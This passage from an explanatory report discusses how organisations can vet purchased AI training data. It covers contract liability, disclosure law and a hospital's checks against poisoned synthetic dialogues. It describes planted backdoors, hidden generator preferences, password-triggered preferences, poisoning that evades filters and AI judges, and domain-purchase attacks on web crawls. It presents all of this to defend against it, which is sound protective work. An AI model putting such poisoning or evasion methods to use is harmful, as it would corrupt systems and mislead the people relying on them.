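Liability is likely to be the hardest term to agree on. Suppose a dataset costs $200,000, the contract limits compensation to the price, and a fault in the data forces the developer to spend $5 million on retraining. The developer would recover 4 per cent of its loss. It may recover nothing if it has to prove that the data caused the model's problem, because data attribution is seldom reliable enough to prove this. A better clause would give the developer a refund or replacement whenever a record turns out to be false,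 even if no one can show its effect on the model.

### Trade secrets, cost and help for attackers

xAI told the court that California's law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and force it to share valuable data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The law has no exemption for trade secrets. Conventus Law, a legal publication, notes that forced disclosure of a secret can count as a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment if it causes economic harm and upsets a company's reasonable expectations.

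California's attorney general defends the state's data disclosure law on the grounds that it only requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Whitmer and Rashkovich (*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, 2026) compare the required summary to an ingredient label, which doesn't reveal the recipe. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that disclosure laws can weaken large companies' control over what the public can learn about their systems.

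The comparison with an ingredient label is persuasive for current law, because a general description of datasets reveals little about how a developer chose and combined them. It would be less persuasive if the law required the details a security team needs, such as prompts, pass marks and instructions to contractors. Those are much closer to a recipe, and laboratories worried about this kind of information when intruders breached Mercor. The EU template partly accommodates the objection by requiring less detail about private data than about public datasets.

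Vendors could meet much of the objection by disclosing this information confidentially to an auditor. The auditor could read the prompts and source passages at the vendor's office and give the buyer only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether a single model wrote the whole dataset and whether that model shares a base model with the buyer's. The buyer should choose the auditor, since one picked and paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also shouldn't take copies away, because holding several companies' secrets would make it an attractive target. A vendor can publish a hash of the dataset without these precautions, since the hash reveals none of the contents if the vendor first adds a secret random number to the data.

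Cost is a weaker objection to disclosure requirements for new data than for old. If a vendor saves 10 kilobytes of source text, prompts and settings for each of 400,000 examples, the records total only 4 gigabytes, and the generating program can save them automatically. Reconstructing the history of data collected years ago may be expensive or impossible, which is why the EU lets providers of older models explain gaps. Audits also take staff time, which burdens small vendors most.

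Suppliers can also argue that a detailed list of sources would help attackers. Someone who knew which websites a developer crawls, and when, could buy a lapsed domain or plant text just before the next visit. The list wouldn't help anyone alter data the developer has already stored, and much of the information is already public for sources such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. But developers tend to return to the same sites, so their next model would still be at risk. Developers could give an auditor the full list immediately and publish it only after checking it for domains that are about to expire.

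## How should an organisation decide which sources to trust?

Few buyers get every record they ask a vendor for, so they have to decide which records they can do without. Suppose a hospital group wants an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages about appointments, tests and medicines. The group plans to fine-tune an open model on 10 million synthetic dialogues from a vendor.

### Before buying

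The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US healthcare organisations, advises hospitals in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) to ask first whether they need AI at all, then to rate the proposed use by the harm an error could do. It rates word prediction as low-impact, advice that a clinician always reviews as medium, sorting patients by urgency as high, and diagnosis without a doctor's review as critical. The guide excludes AI that a hospital develops itself, but its ratings are a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand about purchased data. An assistant that drafts replies is medium-impact if a nurse reads every draft. If it sent the replies itself, the hospital would need much stronger evidence and might find that no vendor could supply it.

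The hospital should ask for a full record of how the vendor generated and selected the dialogues, who checked the medical content, and what qualifications the checkers had. It should refuse to buy if the vendor won't identify the generator, or let the hospital or an auditor test it with the vendor's own prompts, because reading the dialogues can't replace that test. It should also refuse if the vendor can't say whether the seed data included real patients' records.

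Nurses could test the generator by writing a few hundred patient messages and comparing its answers with and without the vendor's prompt. If the generator keeps recommending one brand of painkiller, the hospital has found the problem before paying. If the generator shares a base model with the planned assistant, the hospital can build the assistant on a different base model to make accidental transfer of a hidden trait less likely.

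The hospital can refuse a vendor most easily before it depends on that vendor. In the survey by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28 per cent of respondents, only about five people, said they had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. Though the sample is small, the result suggests that a buyer should plan for a change of supplier. The contract should require notice of breaches and of changes to the generator, and the vendor should supply signed hashes with each delivery.

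### Opening the delivery

The hospital should open the files on a computer that has no network connection, holds no passwords or keys, and can't reach patient records. Otherwise a malicious dataset could give an intruder access to its systems, as happened at Hugging Face.

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises organisations to ban file formats that can run code when loaded, such as Python's pickle, and to use safer ones such as JSON. It also recommends reviewing other people's scripts and running them in a secure environment. Dialogues are only text, so the vendor has no good reason to send a format that needs its own loading program. The hospital should reject any delivery that needs one or whose hash doesn't match. Staff can convert the files to plain text on the isolated computer, copy the text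 to the training system, and then wipe the computer. This stops hidden code from running, but it doesn't remove any poison in the text.

Waiting before training gives other people time to discover a fault. A delay of one day would have avoided the first malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were public for three hours at most. Mercor's investigation ended about three months after the breach, so a delay of two months would have been too short for a customer waiting for the result.

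A delay is most useful for public datasets with many users. If the vendor wrote the dialogues only for this hospital, nobody else is looking for faults, and the delay mainly gives the vendor time to report a breach or a dishonest contractor. The hospital loses little by waiting if it runs its own checks in the meantime. Urgent corrections, such as a new drug warning, shouldn't wait, but there are usually few enough for a pharmacist to read each one.

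### How many dialogues to read

If a share *p* of the dialogues is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad dialogue is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 per cent, the hospital needs a sample of about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Possible fault | Bad dialogues in 10 million | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
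|---|---|---|
| Careless checking throughout | 100,000 (1%) | 300 |
| One careless contractor | 10,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 |
| A planted backdoor | 250 (0.0025%) | 120,000 |

The last row uses the number of documents that planted a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Reviewing 120,000 dialogues at a minute each would take 2,000 hours, about a year's full-time work. The reviewer also has to recognise the bad dialogue, and a pharmacist who would notice a tenfold overdose might miss an odd phrase followed by a slightly strange reply. If reviewers recognise only one bad dialogue in ten, the sample has to be ten times as large, or 1.2 million. No sample is large enough to reveal a hidden trait that no single dialogue expresses.

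By the same rule, if 3,000 random dialogues contain no dangerous advice, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the delivery does, but that could still mean almost 10,000 dangerous dialogues. A spot check is therefore useful for judging the vendor's general quality but unlikely to catch a few planted records. The hospital should decide before the check how many dangerous errors it will accept. Even three in a sample of 3,000 would suggest about 10,000 in the whole delivery, which is a good reason to send it back.

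Reviewers are much more likely to find bad dialogues if they know where to look. Suppose 200,000 of the dialogues mention a dose, and all 250 bad ones are among them. A sample of 2,400 from that group has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad dialogue and takes a week to read. Dividing the delivery into batches doesn't help in the same way. If all 250 were in one of 1,000 equal batches, reading 120 dialogues from that batch would give the same chance, but the hospital doesn't know which batch it is, so it would have to read 120 from each.

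A program can check every dialogue. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of the bad dialogues and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones. It would flag 225 bad dialogues and about 10,000 good ones, and a pharmacist who read 140 of the flagged dialogues at random would probably see a bad one. Filtering works only for faults that are visible in the text. Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly how their attack worked and which preference it planted, but models trained on the filtered data still picked up the preference.

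### Limiting a source's share

A developer can limit the damage from an undetected fault by capping each source's share of the training data. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example mix of 80 per cent high-confidence sources, 15 per cent trusted news and 5 per cent forums. It recommends protecting the record of these percentages cryptographically, because anyone able to change them could give a bad source more influence without altering its data.

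Suppose the hospital also has 200,000 of its own dialogues, based on its nurses' replies, and decides that purchased dialogues may make up at most half of the training mix. It could repeat its own dialogues 50 times to match the 10 million purchased ones, or use each of its own once with 200,000 purchased ones chosen at random. Both mixes are half purchased, but if the delivery contains 250 poisoned dialogues, the first mix includes all of them and the second only about five. Since the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, the second mix is safer.

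The share of poisoned examples can matter too. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 planted a hidden preference as effectively as 4,000 among 10,000, which is the same share. A cap should therefore limit both a source's share of the data and the number of its records.

Using only 200,000 of the 10 million dialogues wastes most of the purchase. Ordering only 200,000 would be cheaper but less safe, because an attacker at the vendor could put all 250 poisoned dialogues into the smaller order. Random selection from the larger order protects the hospital because nobody at the vendor can predict which dialogues the hospital will use.

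### Training with and without the purchase

The hospital can fine-tune one model on its own dialogues and another on a mix of those and the purchased dialogues, then give both the same tests. If only the model trained on the mix favours a particular painkiller, the purchased dialogues are the likely cause, even if nobody can find the ones responsible. Results vary by chance between training runs, so the hospital should train each version more than once. Extra runs are affordable in fine-tuning but seldom in pretraining. The comparison also can't reveal a behaviour that none of the tests triggers.

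A developer with several sources can use separate models to remove behaviour that only some of the sources teach. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each source, then had the copies write new training answers together, one token at a time. In the simplest version, each possible token gets the lowest probability that any copy gave it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If three copies give the word "double" a 2 per cent chance of coming next in advice about a dose, and a fourth, trained on bad data, gives it 60 per cent, the word gets 2 per cent before rescaling. A fresh copy of the base model then learns from the jointly written answers, so the developer has only one model to run.

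In one experiment, the team taught four copies of the base model to classify short requests by what the user wanted, and also taught one, two or three of them to give bad medical advice. They used a stricter rule, which raised or lowered a token's score only if all four copies had moved it in the same direction from the base model. The final models classified 86.4 to 87.5 per cent of requests correctly, compared with 65.8 per cent for the base model. They gave bad advice in only two to four of 80 medical answers, even when three copies had learned to give it. But when the team required only three copies to agree and three had learned to give bad advice, the final model gave it in 36 of 80 answers.

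These results came from datasets the team built for the purpose, with copies of the same kind trained on the same examples. Narang and colleagues point out that the results don't show whether data from real vendors would differ enough, and that one company posing as several could create false agreement. The hospital would need at least one other vendor with an unrelated generator before it could use the method.

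### Voting among models

Another way to limit a source's influence comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts with no records in common, trains a separate model on each part and chooses each answer by a vote among the models. A bad record can affect only the model trained on its part.

Suppose 50 models vote on whether a message is urgent, and the result is 38 to 12. Each corrupted model could at worst take a vote from the winning side and give it to the other, which narrows the gap by two. After 12 such changes the vote is 26 to 24, and the answer stands. A 13th would make it a tie. In general, an answer with V₁ votes against V₂ for the runner-up is safe from *k* corrupted parts if

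V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2*k* + 1.

The guarantee also covers backdoors if the attacker has to poison training data to plant them, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes.

The guarantee depends on how the developer divides the data. Levine and Feizi used a hash to assign each record to a part. If the hospital did that, 250 poisoned dialogues would average about five per part, so nearly every part would contain at least one and the guarantee would fail. If it instead kept each contractor's dialogues together in one part, 250 poisoned dialogues from one contractor would affect only one of the 50 votes.

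The guarantee is cautious because it assumes that a single bad record gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. In practice, five poisoned dialogues among 200,000 might have no effect. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) altered 10 per cent of the examples used to train language models on people's preferences, far more than any guarantee would have covered. Voting among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent in the case where it had worked best on a single model.

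Voting is much less practical for language models than for the image classifiers that Levine and Feizi tested. If the models vote on each token, all of them have to finish before any can start on the next. If they vote on whole phrases, "Take one tablet twice a day" and "One tablet, morning and evening" count as different answers even though they mean the same thing. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 small models in under two hours, but an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 at once would restore the speed but would need far more hardware. The hospital could more easily use voting to make a simple choice, such as whether a message is urgent, than to write replies.

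Voting also doesn't help if one model wrote all 10 million dialogues. If that model has a hidden preference, each of the 50 parts can carry it, and all 50 models trained on them could vote for the same wrong answer. Splitting the purchase between two vendors doesn't help if both use the same generator. A fault in the base model would also reach all 50 models, since they all start from it.

### Before release

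The hospital should now test the assistant itself under several system prompts, checking for related preferences as well as the expected ones. It should also give the vendor's generator the same messages. A fault that appears in both models probably came through the dialogues. One that appears only in the assistant may have come from its base model or from the way the hospital trained it.

If the assistant gives no dangerous advice in 3,000 realistic test messages, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate on similar messages is below 0.1 per cent. At 5,000 messages a day, that could still mean nearly five dangerous drafts a day, so the nurses have to keep reading the drafts.

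The hospital should not release the assistant if it exceeds the error limit set beforehand, or if it differs from the model trained without the purchased data in a way nobody can explain. The hospital can use that other model instead. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that further fine-tuning on trusted data doesn't always work, so it isn't a good reason to release a suspect model. After release, the hospital should keep the replacement available and repeat the tests for every new delivery.

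### Source, data or model

Few organisations can do all of this thoroughly, and experts disagree about what deserves the most effort. The Coalition for Secure AI counts provenance records among the most effective defences against poisoning, because they help an organisation notice when something in the process has gone wrong. Its report includes no experiment to support this claim, and a dishonest vendor can also keep records that look in order.

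Filtering can find a fault before the developer pays for training, which is the main argument for it. But Draganov and colleagues found that their attack still worked after every filter they tried, and they recommended combining provenance, checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model. Their own model audits were less reliable when a password triggered the planted preference.

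Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre recommend controls at every stage, from procurement and service contracts to training data, finished models and systems in use. They don't rank the controls, so their list does little to help an organisation that has to choose between them.

| Failure | Vetting the source | Filtering the data | Auditing the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
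| Plainly wrong advice | Shows whether anyone qualified checked it | Catches much of it | Catches it if the tests cover the subject |
| Chatbot answers sold as human work | Can catch it, if the vendor monitored its workers | Catches some | Seldom |
| Alteration after the vendor signed the file | Catches it by comparing hashes | Catches visible changes | Catches some changes in behaviour |
| Code hidden in the files | Seldom | Too late if opening the files runs it | Too late |
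| Hidden preference of the generator | Can catch it, if the buyer tests the generator | Unreliable | Sometimes |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | Seldom, since an honest vendor may not know of it | Only if the poisoned text looks odd | Seldom |
| Missing rights to the data | Catches it if the records are accurate | Seldom | No |

The hospital should first vet the vendor and test its generator, because refusing is easy at that stage and the hospital may lose access to the generator after the sale. Most of the remaining effort should go into testing the assistant, since this is the only check on the model that will draft replies to patients. Filters take little enough compute to run on all the dialogues, but the pharmacists should review those that mention doses rather than a random sample of the 120,000.

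A developer training on crawled web pages can't question millions of site owners, so it has to rely more on filters and caps. It can still vet the few organisations that collect and process the pages, and it needs to audit the finished model just as carefully.
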